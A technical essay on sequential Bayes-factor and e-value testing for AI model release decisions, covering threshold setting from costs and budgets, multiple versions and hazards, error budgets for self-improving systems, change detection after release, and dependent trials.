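The developer can also change the bet during the test, as long as they choose the new bet before seeing the results it applies to. Grünwald and colleagues describe a study that ends with an e-value of 18, after which another research group collects more data and uses a different prior. Multiplying the two e-values preserves the error limit. In a release test, the developer could likewise start by betting on a 1% failure rate and switch to 5% after a few failures, but the 10% boundary they are trying to rule out must stay fixed.

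## Setting the halt and release thresholds from costs, prior odds and budget

The thresholds of 20 and 1/20 in the running example limit the rate of each kind of error to 5%. That choice does not account for how much damage each error does, how likely the model was to be unacceptable before testing, or how many trials the developer can run.

### The break-even point for a single decision

Suppose testing is over and the developer must either release the model or hold it back. Kaur derives the threshold from the loss ratio L, which is the cost of releasing an unacceptable model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing is the cheaper choice when:

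P(unacceptable) × cost of a false release ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay

Rearranging this gives posterior odds of at most 1/L. The posterior odds are the prior odds, O, multiplied by the Bayes factor, so the developer should release when:

Bayes factor ≤ 1 ÷ (L × O)

If a false release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and the prior odds are even, the threshold is 1/100. The table gives the threshold for other values and the number of consecutive passes needed to reach it in the running example.

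| Loss ratio L | Prior odds 1 to 9 | Prior odds 1 to 1 | Prior odds 4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/2.2 (15 passes) | 1/20 (56 passes) | 1/80 (82 passes) |
| 100 | 1/11 (45 passes) | 1/100 (86 passes) | 1/400 (111 passes) |
| 1,000 | 1/111 (88 passes) | 1/1,000 (128 passes) | 1/4,000 (154 passes) |

A developer who sets the threshold from a tolerated error rate of 5% uses 1/20 in every cell, which minimizes expected loss only when L × O is 20. Releasing at 1/20 implies that a false release is 180 times as bad as a delay at prior odds of 1 to 9, but only 5 times as bad at prior odds of 4 to 1. A fixed error rate therefore gives false releases the least weight when the model looked worst before testing.

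The cost formula has the opposite weakness, because a developer who is confident in its own model can enter low prior odds and get a threshold of 1/2.2, which only limits false releases to 45%. It is safer to calculate both thresholds and use the stricter one, so that the error limit holds even if the prior odds are wrong.

Disagreement about L matters less than one might expect, because the number of passes grows with the logarithm of L × O. Doubling the loss ratio adds about 13 passes in the example, and multiplying it by ten adds about 43. Each failure also adds about 13, since it doubles the Bayes factor:

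| Failures so far | Passes needed at 1/20 | Passes needed at 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 | 86 |
| 1 | 69 | 98 |
| 2 | 82 | 111 |
| 3 | 94 | 124 |
| 5 | 120 | 150 |

Statistics can't determine L, so somebody still has to choose it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, discuss a closely related choice, the level of risk at which a model becomes unacceptable. This choice involves trade-offs in how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to count the cost of safety measures, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide. They also recommend that such limits inform release decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. The same caution applies to L because choosing it requires estimating the damage a released model would do.

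### When fixed thresholds are the best ones

During a test, the developer can halt the model, release it, or run another trial. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that, for given error rates, fixed thresholds need the fewest trials on average. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, instead assigned a cost to each wrong action and to further sampling, and solved the problem explicitly for two actions and a constant cost per observation.

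Schultzberg and Frånberg present the argument in a form that also applies to a release test. Let π be the current probability that the model is unacceptable. The expected cost of releasing now is π times the cost of a false release, which rises linearly with π. The expected cost of halting now is (1 − π) times the cost of a needless halt, which falls linearly with π. A developer who stops testing will choose the option with the lower expected cost, so the expected cost of stopping rises with π until the two lines cross, then falls.

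The expected cost of any complete plan for the rest of the test is also a straight line in π, because it is a weighted average of the plan's cost if the model is unacceptable and its cost if the model is acceptable. The cost of the best plan at each π is the lowest of these lines, which together form a curve that bends downward. The curve starts and ends above the tent, because another trial wastes money when the developer is already certain. It can therefore dip below the tent only over a single interval in the middle. The developer should keep testing while π is inside that interval and stop when it leaves.

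If each trial costs the same and there is no deadline, a developer with a given π faces the same decision problem at trial 10 as at trial 1,000, so the interval stays fixed. Since π rises and falls with the Bayes factor, the ends of the interval correspond to two fixed Bayes factor thresholds.

Schultzberg and Frånberg prove that a pair of Bayes factor thresholds is the best rule whenever the expected cost of each action is linear in π, although a deadline can make the thresholds change over time. When each hypothesis is a single failure rate, every cost that depends only on the true rate meets this condition. The condition can fail when "unacceptable" covers many rates and the damage depends on which one is true. A model that probably fails 12% of trials and one that probably fails 40% could have the same π, but releasing the second would do far more harm.

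The best thresholds can be far from any conventional value. Schultzberg and Frånberg applied a published formula for the value of a product launch, which counts customers' experience during the test, later revenue and the cost of launching. With representative figures, the company should launch at a Bayes factor of about 0.42 in favour of an improvement, even though that value is slight evidence against one.

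### Why the two thresholds should differ

The break-even point, 1/(L × O), lies between the best halt and release thresholds. A developer who can still run another trial should therefore require stronger evidence for release than Kaur's formula does.

For the running example, Wald's approximation shows how much stronger. Let A be the halt threshold and B the release threshold, with even prior odds. Measure the cost of a needless halt, H, and the cost of a false release, R, in trials. At each threshold, the cost of continuing must meet the cost of stopping smoothly, without a kink. That condition leads to two equations:

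H = 59.9 × ln(A/B) + 48.4 × (A − B)

R = 48.4 × ln(A/B) + 59.9 × (1/B − 1/A)

The constants are 1/0.0167 and 1/0.0207, the inverses of the average movement of the log Bayes factor per trial for acceptable and unacceptable models. If a needless halt costs as much as 1,000 trials, the solutions are:

| Loss ratio L | Break-even point | Halt at | Release at | False halts | False releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
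| 1 | 1 | 14.3 | 1/12.6 | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| 20 | 1/20 | 10.6 | 1/328 | 9.4% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1/100 | 8.8 | 1/1,663 | 11.4% | 0.05% |

The error rates don't account for overshoot, so the true rate of false halts is somewhat lower. As the loss from a false release grows, the release threshold becomes more than 100 times as strict, while the halt threshold falls only from 14.3 to 8.8. With a loss ratio of 100, the shortest possible release takes 138 straight passes, compared with 86 at the break-even point. The extra 52 trials are worth running because they add little loss compared with a false release.

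Symmetric thresholds such as 20 and 1/20 are close to the best choice only when wrongly halting a model and wrongly releasing one are about equally bad. For most dangerous capabilities, wrongly releasing is worse, because a developer can investigate a halted model, fix it and test it again, but can't recall a model's weights once others have downloaded them.

A low halt threshold also halts unacceptable models sooner. With a release threshold of 1/100, halting at 3 instead of 20 reduces the average test of an unacceptable model from about 142 trials to 51. With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, a developer is better off holding the model back without testing it if a needless halt costs less than running about 440 trials.

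With a halt threshold of 3 and a release threshold of 1/100, the developer wrongly halts between a sixth and a third of acceptable models. If one model in ten is unacceptable, between 60% and 75% of halted models are acceptable. A developer who learns that most halts are false alarms will probably look for ways around the rule.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the decision to withhold open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Withholding gives defenders a head start, but that benefit disappears as attackers find substitutes more quickly. If the head start is the only benefit and every delay has a downside, the best length of delay shrinks to zero too. The loss ratio should therefore be lower for a model whose dangerous abilities are already available elsewhere, because releasing it adds less harm. The argument for a low halt threshold is much stronger for a model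 that would be the first with such an ability.

### How a limited budget moves the thresholds

Fixed thresholds are not optimal when testing has to end by a certain trial. In *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, Frazier and Yu prove that the two thresholds should move towards each other until they meet. The chance to run more trials is worth less as the deadline approaches, so the developer should accept weaker evidence. The result also holds when the deadline is uncertain, as long as its probability distribution is known.

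On the last trial, the only options are to release or halt, so the two thresholds meet at the break-even point, which is 1/100 in the example with a loss ratio of 100. As the deadline approaches, the release threshold rises to this value, which makes release easier. The halt threshold falls to the same value from almost 9 when the deadline is distant.

*Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) likewise finds that the upper threshold never rises as the end of the test approaches, whereas both thresholds are constant in Wald's test. In Schultzberg and Frånberg's ten-period launch example, the threshold stays roughly constant for the first six periods and then declines.

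Moving the thresholds affects the two error guarantees differently. Releasing a model only when the Bayes factor is at most 1/100 keeps false releases to at most 1%, however the release threshold moves below 1/100. But a halt threshold of 1/100 puts no limit on false halts. A test that ended with a Bayes factor of 1/50 would halt the model even though the evidence favoured "acceptable" by 50 to 1.

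Frazier and Yu assume that the penalty for running out of time is at least half the penalty for a wrong decision, which is the expected penalty for guessing when the odds are even. If the penalty for running out of time is smaller, the thresholds can move apart as the deadline approaches, because letting the time expire is better than risking a wrong choice. A developer who faces no consequences when a release test ends undecided has the same reason to avoid a verdict.

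A budget also changes how much power a test loses to the error guarantee. Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, looked for the test most likely to reject a false hypothesis before a hard deadline, with both hypotheses simple. The best test has the same power as a conventional one with a fixed sample size. For normally distributed data it never stops early, and for pass/fail data it can, but seldom long before the deadline. A threshold designed for open-ended testing gives up some of that power so that testers can decide earlier or continue testing.

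A developer can recover part of the loss by adjusting the threshold to the budget. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) points out that a threshold calibrated to a preset maximum length can be lower and still keep its error guarantee. In the running example, suppose the developer looks only after 100, 200 and 300 trials and halts at a Bayes factor of 20. Relaxing the release threshold from 1/20 to 1/7 changes the results as follows:

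| Release threshold | Most failures allowed at each look | Unacceptable models released | Acceptable models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3, 10, 17 | 1.7% | 79.1% |
| 1/7 | 4, 11, 19 | 4.3% | 90.1% |

A release threshold of 1/7 releases many more acceptable models than 1/20 and, with these three looks, keeps false releases to 4.3%. If the developer extended the test or looked more often, the only general limit on false releases would be 1/7, or about 14%. A threshold of 1/20 leaves more tests undecided, but its 5% limit holds even if the developer doesn't keep to the schedule.

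### Rare harms

Kaur applies the cost formula to a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even prior odds. The threshold is 1/100, and the acceptable failure rate is half the unacceptable one. The table also includes the running example and the number of extra passes needed after each failure.

| Unacceptable rate | Trials needed without a failure | Extra passes per failure |
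|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86 | 13 |
| 1% | 915 | 138 |
| 0.1% | 9,204 | 1,385 |
| 0.01% | 92,097 | 13,862 |

With failure rates of 1% and 0.5% under the two hypotheses, each pass multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.99/0.995, so 915 passes without a failure bring it from 1 to just below 1/100. This assumes that the trials are independent and the scoring rule doesn't change.

They also assume that the model never fails. A model that fails 0.5% of trials is barely acceptable, but it has only about a 1% chance of getting through 915 trials without a failure. A developer who planned 915 trials would therefore hold back about 99% of such models. The developer would release an unacceptable model in only about 0.01% of tests, although the threshold allows up to 1%. A sequential test that permits failures and halts at a Bayes factor of 20 would release about 95% of the barely acceptable models, after an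 average of roughly 2,700 trials.

The test can be much shorter if the two rates are further apart. If "acceptable" meant a failure rate of 0.1% instead of 0.5%, a clean run of 509 trials would be enough, and a model with that failure rate would pass all 509 trials 60% of the time. However, the developer would no longer have a guarantee of a high release rate for models that fail between 0.1% and 0.5% of trials.

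With a fixed budget, some harms are too rare to test in this way. Kaur solves the formula for the shortest possible release for the failure rate instead of the number of trials. With a budget of N trials, and with r again the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one and τ the release threshold, the lowest unacceptable rate that the test can rule out is:

lowest rate ≈ ln(1/τ) ÷ [N × (1 − r)]

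Kaur uses a ceiling of 100,000 trials. With r at one half, the limits are:

| Release threshold | Lowest unacceptable rate the test can rule out |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.0014%, or 1 in 72,000 |
| 1/20 | 0.0060%, or 1 in 17,000 |
| 1/100 | 0.0092%, or 1 in 11,000 |

Below these rates, even a run with no failures leaves the Bayes factor short of the threshold. Because the limits assume no failures, the unacceptable rate would have to be about three times as high for tests of a barely acceptable model to average at most 100,000 trials at a threshold of 1/100. Kaur doesn't say that any particular danger falls below the limit, because the true rates for harms such as help with biological weapons are largely unmeasured.

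Doubling the budget only halves the limit. Kaur is more hopeful about improving detection. Counting borderline answers as failures, or using a procedure that elicits failures more often, can make a category testable again. The developer then has to restate both hypotheses in terms of the new count, and the result is useful only if borderline answers are a good guide to dangerous ones. Where neither approach works, Kaur concludes that the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

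### What happens when the budget runs out

For a harm below the limit, every test of a model that doesn't fail ends undecided, so the default is the real decision. It matters for common harms too. In the design with three looks and thresholds of 20 and 1/20, 15.6% of unacceptable models and 19.8% of acceptable ones are undecided after 300 trials. The developer could halt them all, release them all, or follow whichever hypothesis the final Bayes factor favours:

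| Decision on undecided models | Unacceptable models released | Acceptable models held back |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 1.7% | 20.9% |
| Follow the Bayes factor | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| Release | 17.3% | 1.1% |

Only the first default stays within the 5% limit on false releases, but it exceeds the limit on false halts, which rise from 1.1% to 20.9% of acceptable models.

The best default depends on how bad a false release is relative to a needless halt. Following the Bayes factor instead of halting releases another 3.5% of unacceptable models and 16% of acceptable ones. At even prior odds, that is worthwhile only if a false release is less than about 4.6 times as bad as a needless halt. If it is at least 20 times as bad, halting every undecided model gives the lowest expected loss, because each still has a Bayes factor above the break-even point of 1/20.

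*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for the smaller decision of whether to release an answer an AI system has generated. With a 10% error limit, a rule that accumulated evidence over several steps released answers on 77% of the tasks the system could solve and on none of those it couldn't. With a 20% limit, a rule that judged each step separately released answers on 99% of the solvable tasks but also on 6.7% of the unsolvable ones.

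The developer can extend the test instead of stopping, and both 5% limits still hold. The rule should specify in advance whether the test can be extended and require that the model stay unreleased in the meantime. Otherwise, the developer could release the model before the test reaches a decision and describe the remaining trials as future work.

The default also affects how much testing a developer will want to do. If undecided models are released, a developer in a hurry benefits from a small budget. With a maximum of four trials in the running example, every model would be released, because reaching the halt threshold of 20 takes at least five failures. If undecided models are halted, release is impossible with fewer than 56 trials, so a developer who wants to release a model has to allow at least that many.

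## Testing many versions, many candidates and many hazards

The 1/k limit covers only one continuous test, and developers usually run more than one. They revise a model and test it again, compare several candidates, and check for several kinds of harm. Each new test adds another chance of falsely crossing the threshold.

If each test independently errs 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false crossing in m tests is 1 − 0.95ᵐ:

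| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false crossing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

A developer who restarts the test often enough will eventually release any model. In the running example, a model that fails 10% of trials passes each fresh test about 4.7% of the time. Retesting that model until it passes takes 21 tests on average, or about 3,000 trials. If the developer had kept all the results in one Bayes factor, the chance of ever releasing the model would have stayed below 5%.

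*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) deliberately restarts the evidence at 1 for each change that an AI agent proposes to its own prompt. A task that only the changed agent solves multiplies the evidence by 1.5, and a task that only the old agent solves halves it. The agent adopts the change when the evidence reaches 20, so eight wins in a row are enough. In experiments with one real improvement among useless changes, this rule adopted only the improvement, while 30% to 42% of the changes adopted by a rule that kept any higher score were false improvements. But ZayxShawn points out that the 5% limit on false adoptions applies to each change and not to the whole run, so 100 useless changes could lead to as many as five false adoptions on average. That may be acceptable for prompts, which are easy to change back, but it is much less acceptable when an error means releasing a dangerous model.

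### Candidates and hazards

Testing several candidates and keeping the best also raises the chance of releasing an unacceptable model. Suppose a developer runs 100 trials on each of eight models that all fail 10% of the time. There is a 63% chance that the best result is six failures or fewer, which looks much more like the result of an acceptable model. If the developer instead runs the full sequential test on all eight, at least one reaches the release threshold about 32% of the time.

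The simplest remedy is to choose a candidate using one set of trials and then test only that candidate on new trials, starting from a Bayes factor of 1. The final test needs no correction for the number of candidates, because it excludes the trials used to choose that candidate.

Testing several hazard categories requires a correction to the halt threshold but not to the release threshold. Suppose the developer keeps a separate Bayes factor for each of ten hazards, releases the model only if all ten fall to 1/20, and halts it if any one reaches 20. A model that is unacceptable in even one category can be released only if that category's Bayes factor wrongly falls to 1/20, which happens at most 5% of the time. An acceptable model, however, has ten chances of a false halt. If the categories are independent, the developer halts about a third of the models that are acceptable in all ten.

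### Splitting an error budget

An error budget limits the total probability of a false decision across a series of tests. To keep the probability of any false release over ten versions to 5%, the developer can allow each version 0.5%, which means a release threshold of 1/200 instead of 1/20. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances, so this works even if the tests are related.

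The cost grows slowly, because the number of trials depends on the logarithm of the threshold. These figures use Wald's approximation and leave the halt threshold at 20:

| Versions sharing the 5% budget | Release threshold | Shortest possible release | Average trials for an acceptable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/20 | 56 | 162 |
| 10 | 1/200 | 98 | 292 |
| 20 | 1/400 | 111 | 332 |
| 100 | 1/2,000 | 141 | 423 |

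A budget for 100 versions makes each test only about 2.6 times as long as a budget for one.

If nobody knows how many versions there will be, the developer can give each one a smaller share of the error budget than the last. A common schedule gives version r a share of 6/(π²r²), and these shares never add up to more than 1, however many versions there are. With a 5% budget, the release threshold is about 1/33 for the first version, 1/132 for the second and 1/3,290 for the tenth. The schedule gives most of the budget to early versions, which may be the ones the developer is least likely to release.

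*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extends the budget to systems that reuse one set of test tasks in every round. Its method, REUSE, reports only which candidate won, if any, to the system that proposes changes. Later candidates can therefore adapt to the test set only through these verdicts, and REUSE reserves part of the budget for every possible sequence of them.

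The number of possible sequences soon becomes enormous. Suppose there are eight candidates per round, 10,000 tasks and a 5% error budget, and each candidate's result differs from the current system's on 10% of tasks. In the first round, the error limit for each comparison is 1/640, and REUSE can reliably detect improvements as small as 1.2 percentage points. By round 100, after five accepted changes, the limit is below 1 in 10²⁰, but the smallest improvement it can reliably detect rises only to 3.1 points. In experiments lasting 200 rounds, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by rival methods were false improvements, compared with none for REUSE. REUSE's final performance was within 0.04 points of the best rival methods.

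### Averaging the evidence

The developer can average the Bayes factors of the ten hazard categories and halt when the average reaches 20. If the model is acceptable in every category, each Bayes factor has an expected value of at most 1, so the average does too, even if the categories are related. The chance of a false halt is then at most 5%.

A single Bayes factor of 200, or two of 100, is enough to bring the average to 20. Averaging therefore halts a model at least as early as a threshold of 200 for each hazard would. *E-values* (2019) proves that no other valid rule that treats all the e-values alike can give a combined value that is both above 1 and higher than the average. The drawback is that a high average shows that something is wrong but not which hazard is responsible.

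The developer must average the hazards' values from the same moment, not the peak value each hazard has reached. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, construct a case with two hypotheses in which averaging the peaks raises the error rate to about 1.08 times its limit. The developer can safely average peaks after shrinking them, for example by replacing each peak M with √M − 1, but a peak must then reach 441 to count as 20. A separate threshold of 200 for each hazard avoids this problem, because Ville's inequality already covers the peak value.

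Averaging Bayes factors across hazard categories is unsafe for release decisions. If one category favours "acceptable" by 200 to 1, the average across ten categories is at least 20 to 1, even if the other nine provide no reassurance. A high average shows only that at least one category is acceptable, but a release requires every category to be acceptable.

### Controlling the false discovery rate

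A developer with many models to judge could instead limit the false discovery rate, here the expected share of released models that are unacceptable. The e-BH procedure does this without the prior odds that the earlier formula required, and counts the share as zero when no model is released. The more models the developer releases together, the less evidence each one needs. With ten candidates and a 5% limit:

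| Models released together | Each needs a Bayes factor of at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/100 |
| 5 | 1/40 |
| 10 | 1/20 |

The guarantee holds under any dependence between the final e-values. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that if the developer uses the combined results to decide when to stop, each record must also remain valid given the information in the others so far.

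Under this procedure, testing one model further can reverse the decision to release another. Suppose two candidates each have a Bayes factor of 1/25. Both qualify, because two models released together each need a Bayes factor of 1/20 or less. If the developer then tests one of them further and its Bayes factor rises to 1/15, it no longer qualifies. The other doesn't qualify either, because a model released alone needs 1/40 or less. A public commitment that allowed this would be hard to defend.

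The procedure suits large numbers of smaller decisions. In *ERCIM News* in 2026, Lindon of Netflix describes "canary tests", in which a company tries new software on a small share of devices and withdraws it if performance gets worse. The company may monitor hundreds of related metrics in one test. He recommends using e-BH within each test and, across successive tests, an online version that handles hypotheses as they arrive.

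Strict error budgets can prevent nearly all changes from being accepted in a long series. *TAME* (2026) describes the Statistical Gödel Machine as spreading one budget over all rounds of an agent's self-modification to limit the chance of accepting even one harmful change. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) compared two versions of it with their own method, TRUST, which controls the share of accepted changes that are harmful. In runs of 30 rounds, one version of the Gödel Machine never accepted a change, and the other accepted three across all the runs. Of the changes that TRUST accepted, an average of 2.78% were not improvements, compared with 45.59% for a rule that accepted any change with a higher score.

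The comparison favors TRUST, whose settings allowed a harmful share of up to 30% and counted a change as harmful only if it lowered the score by at least 10 percentage points. A strict error budget can also work well when differences are large. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) limited the chance of making even one false claim about which of two models was better. With ten models, their method settled 41 of the 45 comparisons on a mathematics benchmark after two complete runs.

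For dangerous capabilities, the strict budget is still the better choice, because a 5% false discovery rate would allow an average of one in 20 released models to be unacceptable.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

When a developer updates a model that has already passed, the Bayes factor can continue from its old value or return to 1. If it continues, the good record of the old version protects the new one. From 1/20, it takes nine straight failures to reach the halt threshold of 20, compared with five from a fresh start. The protection grows as the record gets longer. The last row of the table starts from the earlier example of 50 failures in 1,000 trials:

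| Bayes factor when the new version arrives | Straight failures needed to halt | Average trials to halt a version that fails 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (reset) | 5 | 145 |
| 1/20 | 9 | 290 |
| 1 in 18 million | 29 | 950 |

The averages assume that only the halt threshold is in use and ignore overshoot.

Carrying the evidence over preserves the limit on false halts. If every version is acceptable, the Bayes factor never grows on average, so the chance of a false halt over the model's history is at most 5%. The limit on false releases no longer holds, because the proof requires the model to have been unacceptable from the first trial. An unacceptable new version could start with the previous version's Bayes factor of 1/20 and qualify for release before anyone had tested it.

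A reset fixes this but gives every version a new chance of error, which the developer has to count against the error budget. Resetting is still worthwhile for releases, because carried-over evidence gives no assurance about the new version, while raising the threshold for ten versions adds about 130 trials to the average test of an acceptable model.

### Watching for a change after release

A developer knows when it updates a model, but the failure rate can also change without warning, for example when users discover a new way around its safeguards. The developer can use change-detection statistics to look for such a change without knowing when it happened.

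The CUSUM statistic works like a Bayes factor that returns to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so good results never build up into protection. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic adds 1 before each multiplication:

new value = (old value + 1) × (2 after a failure, 0.947 after a pass)

The statistic starts at 0. It works like the winnings of a gambler who stakes a new dollar before every trial, so one bet always starts just before the change. After a long run of passes, whether 200 or 20,000, the statistic settles at about 18. Nine straight failures then take it past 10,000.

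Since the gambler stakes one dollar per trial, the statistic has an expected value of n after n trials of a model that fails 5% of the time. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) generalise this idea in *E-detectors* to any non-negative statistic whose expected value, whenever the tester stops, is at most the expected number of trials run. They call such a statistic an e-detector. If an alarm sounds when an e-detector reaches b, the average time to a false alarm is at least b trials. A threshold of 20 would be useless here because it guarantees an average of only 20 trials before a false alarm. A threshold of 10,000 is more practical.

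An e-detector's guarantee is much weaker than a lifetime limit on false alarms. A Bayes factor threshold of 20 gives an acceptable model at least a 95% chance of never triggering a halt, whereas an e-detector with a threshold of 10,000 may be certain to raise a false alarm eventually. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that with a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm within t trials is at most t/b. With a threshold of 10,000, that limit is 5% for the first 500 trials but reaches 100% by trial 10,000. A guarantee about only the average time to a false alarm would be weaker still. Ramdas gives the example of an alarm that sounds on the first trial half the time and on the seventh otherwise, for an average of four trials.

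Change detection can also have a lifetime limit if the gambler's stakes on all the new bets add up to at most one dollar. Shin and colleagues note that the time needed to detect a change then grows with the logarithm of when it happens. Suppose the bet that begins at trial j gets a stake of 1/[j(j + 1)], and the failure rate rises to 10% at trial 1,000. The bet that begins at that trial has a stake of about a millionth of a dollar and needs about 810 trials to reach $20, compared with 145 for a stake of a full dollar. If the change comes at trial 100,000 instead, the bet that begins then needs about 1,260 trials.

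The choice depends on what an alarm triggers. An occasional false alarm is reasonable in exchange for faster detection if the alarm starts an investigation, but a lifetime limit on false alarms is more appropriate if it leads to permanent withdrawal of the model.

### BranchCert: one budget for many rounds

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes BranchCert, which applies an error budget to programs that improve themselves. In each round, a program proposes several edited copies of itself and keeps at most one. BranchCert can accept a named candidate, find that none is good enough, or report that its testing budget ran out, in which case the program stays as it is.

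In the main experiment, the language model Qwen3.5-9B rewrote its own system prompt, the standing instructions that guide its answers. The experiment ran six chains of eight rounds, with eight candidate prompts per round. A candidate qualified if it raised accuracy by at least 2 percentage points on 1,500 mathematics tasks and lowered it by no more than 2 points on 1,500 general-knowledge tasks. Scoring all eight candidates and the current prompt on every task would take 27,000 runs per round.

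BranchCert works through the tasks in a random order that all the candidates share, so it needs to run the current version only once per task. It uses betting processes to work out what results the full set of scores could still give, and stops once the verdict is clear. A variant of the method predicts the new scores from those of earlier rounds and bets only on the prediction errors. Poor predictions make the test longer but don't weaken the error guarantee.

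The rounds of a chain share a 5% error budget through the inverse-square schedule described above. Each round splits its share equally between the two possible wrong verdicts, then splits the half for wrong acceptances among the eight candidates. Accepting a candidate therefore takes betting evidence of about 530 in the first round and 33,700 in the eighth. Ruling one out takes less, about 130 in the first round. The verdict "none is good enough" is wrong only if a candidate that qualifies is ruled out, so that half of the budget has to cover only the two sets of tasks.

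Wang and colleagues replayed the 48 rounds in eight random orders each. The version with predictions needed 19.4% of the runs on average, the version without them needed 23.2%, and neither gave a wrong verdict. In 41 of the 48 rounds, no candidate was good enough. A common shortcut is to accept the first candidate that beats the current version on three tasks without doing worse on a small control set. This shortcut wrongly accepted a candidate 57.8% of the time. In an improvement loop that used it, 18 of the 22 accepted changes did not qualify, and the program ended up worse at mathematics than it was at the start.

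A verdict counts as wrong here if it disagrees with the full set of scores on the chosen tasks. The guarantee doesn't extend to new tasks, although the final prompts gained an average of 4.9 points on 500 new mathematics problems. A safety test would have the same limitation, since a certified model could still fail on requests that the test set doesn't represent.

### Continual validation: a limit for the life of a system

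Continual validation addresses new data more directly. Sun, Zeng and Wang introduced it in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) for AI systems that analyse data and make decisions, such as whether to launch a product feature. Developers or the system itself may propose any number of updates, and the method limits the chance of ever deploying a version that makes too many false positive decisions.

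The validator freezes each proposed version and then simulates new datasets in which the correct answer is "no effect". It deploys the version only if an upper confidence bound on the false positive rate is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. The chance of ever deploying a version whose false positive rate exceeds 4.52% is at most 0.5%, so the error rate of each later decision is at most about 5%.

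Of the 0.5%, the method reserves 0.1% for errors in a reference analysis and spreads the other 0.4% over the updates using BranchCert's inverse-square schedule. The first update gets about 0.24% and the tenth about 0.0024%. By the paper's formula, the hundredth update needs at most about 2.4 times as many simulated datasets as the first to give a good version the same chance of passing. The method doesn't divide the budget among scenarios, because a version has to pass all of them, just as a release has to pass every hazard category. Unlike a Bayes factor test, the method must finish all its simulations before deciding, because its confidence bounds don't allow early stopping.

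Sun, Zeng and Wang tried the method on two AI analysts. One judged whether two drug products deliver the same amount of active substance, and the other decided whether to launch features in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and they repeated the process 20 times:

| | Drug comparison | Feature launches |
|---|---|---|
| Highest false positive rate without validation | 9.8% | 18.3% |
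| Highest rate with continual validation | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Detection power, compared with ideal selection of valid updates | 82% | 96% |

In the second case, deploying an update whenever it improved the detection of real effects was worse than no validation, with a false positive rate of up to 81.7%. In one run, Claude proposed checking the results every day, which raised the false positive rate to 17%. The validator rejected the update, and Claude then devised a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and used an adjusted threshold on the last day.

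The guarantee covers only the simulated scenarios. In the drug example, 24 of 690 other scenarios had error rates above 5%, the highest being 5.8%. This problem is harder for safety testers because they can't simulate how a new model will respond to a dangerous request. They have to run every version of the model on new trials, and the guarantee will be only as reliable as those trials.

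## Trials that depend on each other or are chosen in response to earlier results

The 5% limit on false halts holds only if an acceptable model fails each trial at most 5% of the time, whatever the earlier results were. Many safety tests break this condition because testers sample the same prompt several times, write many prompts from one template, or concentrate on topics where the model has already failed.

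### Counting the same evidence more than once

Suppose the developer in the running example samples each prompt five times, and the five answers always all pass or all fail. If the developer counts them as five separate trials, each failed prompt multiplies the Bayes factor by 2⁵, or 32. A failure on the first prompt is enough to halt the model. A failure on the second is also enough, because five passes lower the Bayes factor only to 0.763, and 0.763 × 32 is 24.4. An acceptable model has a 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% chance of failing at least one of its first two prompts, which is already almost twice the limit.

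The bet is no longer fair. For an acceptable model, the average multiplier per prompt should be 1, but it is:

0.05 × 32 + 0.95 × 0.763 = 1.60 + 0.72 = 2.32

If the developer keeps testing until the Bayes factor reaches 20 or 1/20, they will halt 27% of acceptable models and release 39% of unacceptable ones. Most of the false releases happen because 12 prompts without a failure are now enough for release, and 28% of unacceptable models pass all 12.

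Dependence causes this problem only because the developer used the wrong probabilities. Once the developer has seen the first answer to a prompt, the other four have probability 1 under both hypotheses, so each should multiply the Bayes factor by 1 ÷ 1, which leaves it unchanged. Counting each prompt once gives the correct Bayes factor.

Answers to related prompts are usually similar but not identical. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect:

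design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. Five identical answers have a design effect of 5, so they count as one trial. Clusters of 25 paraphrases with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 such prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones.

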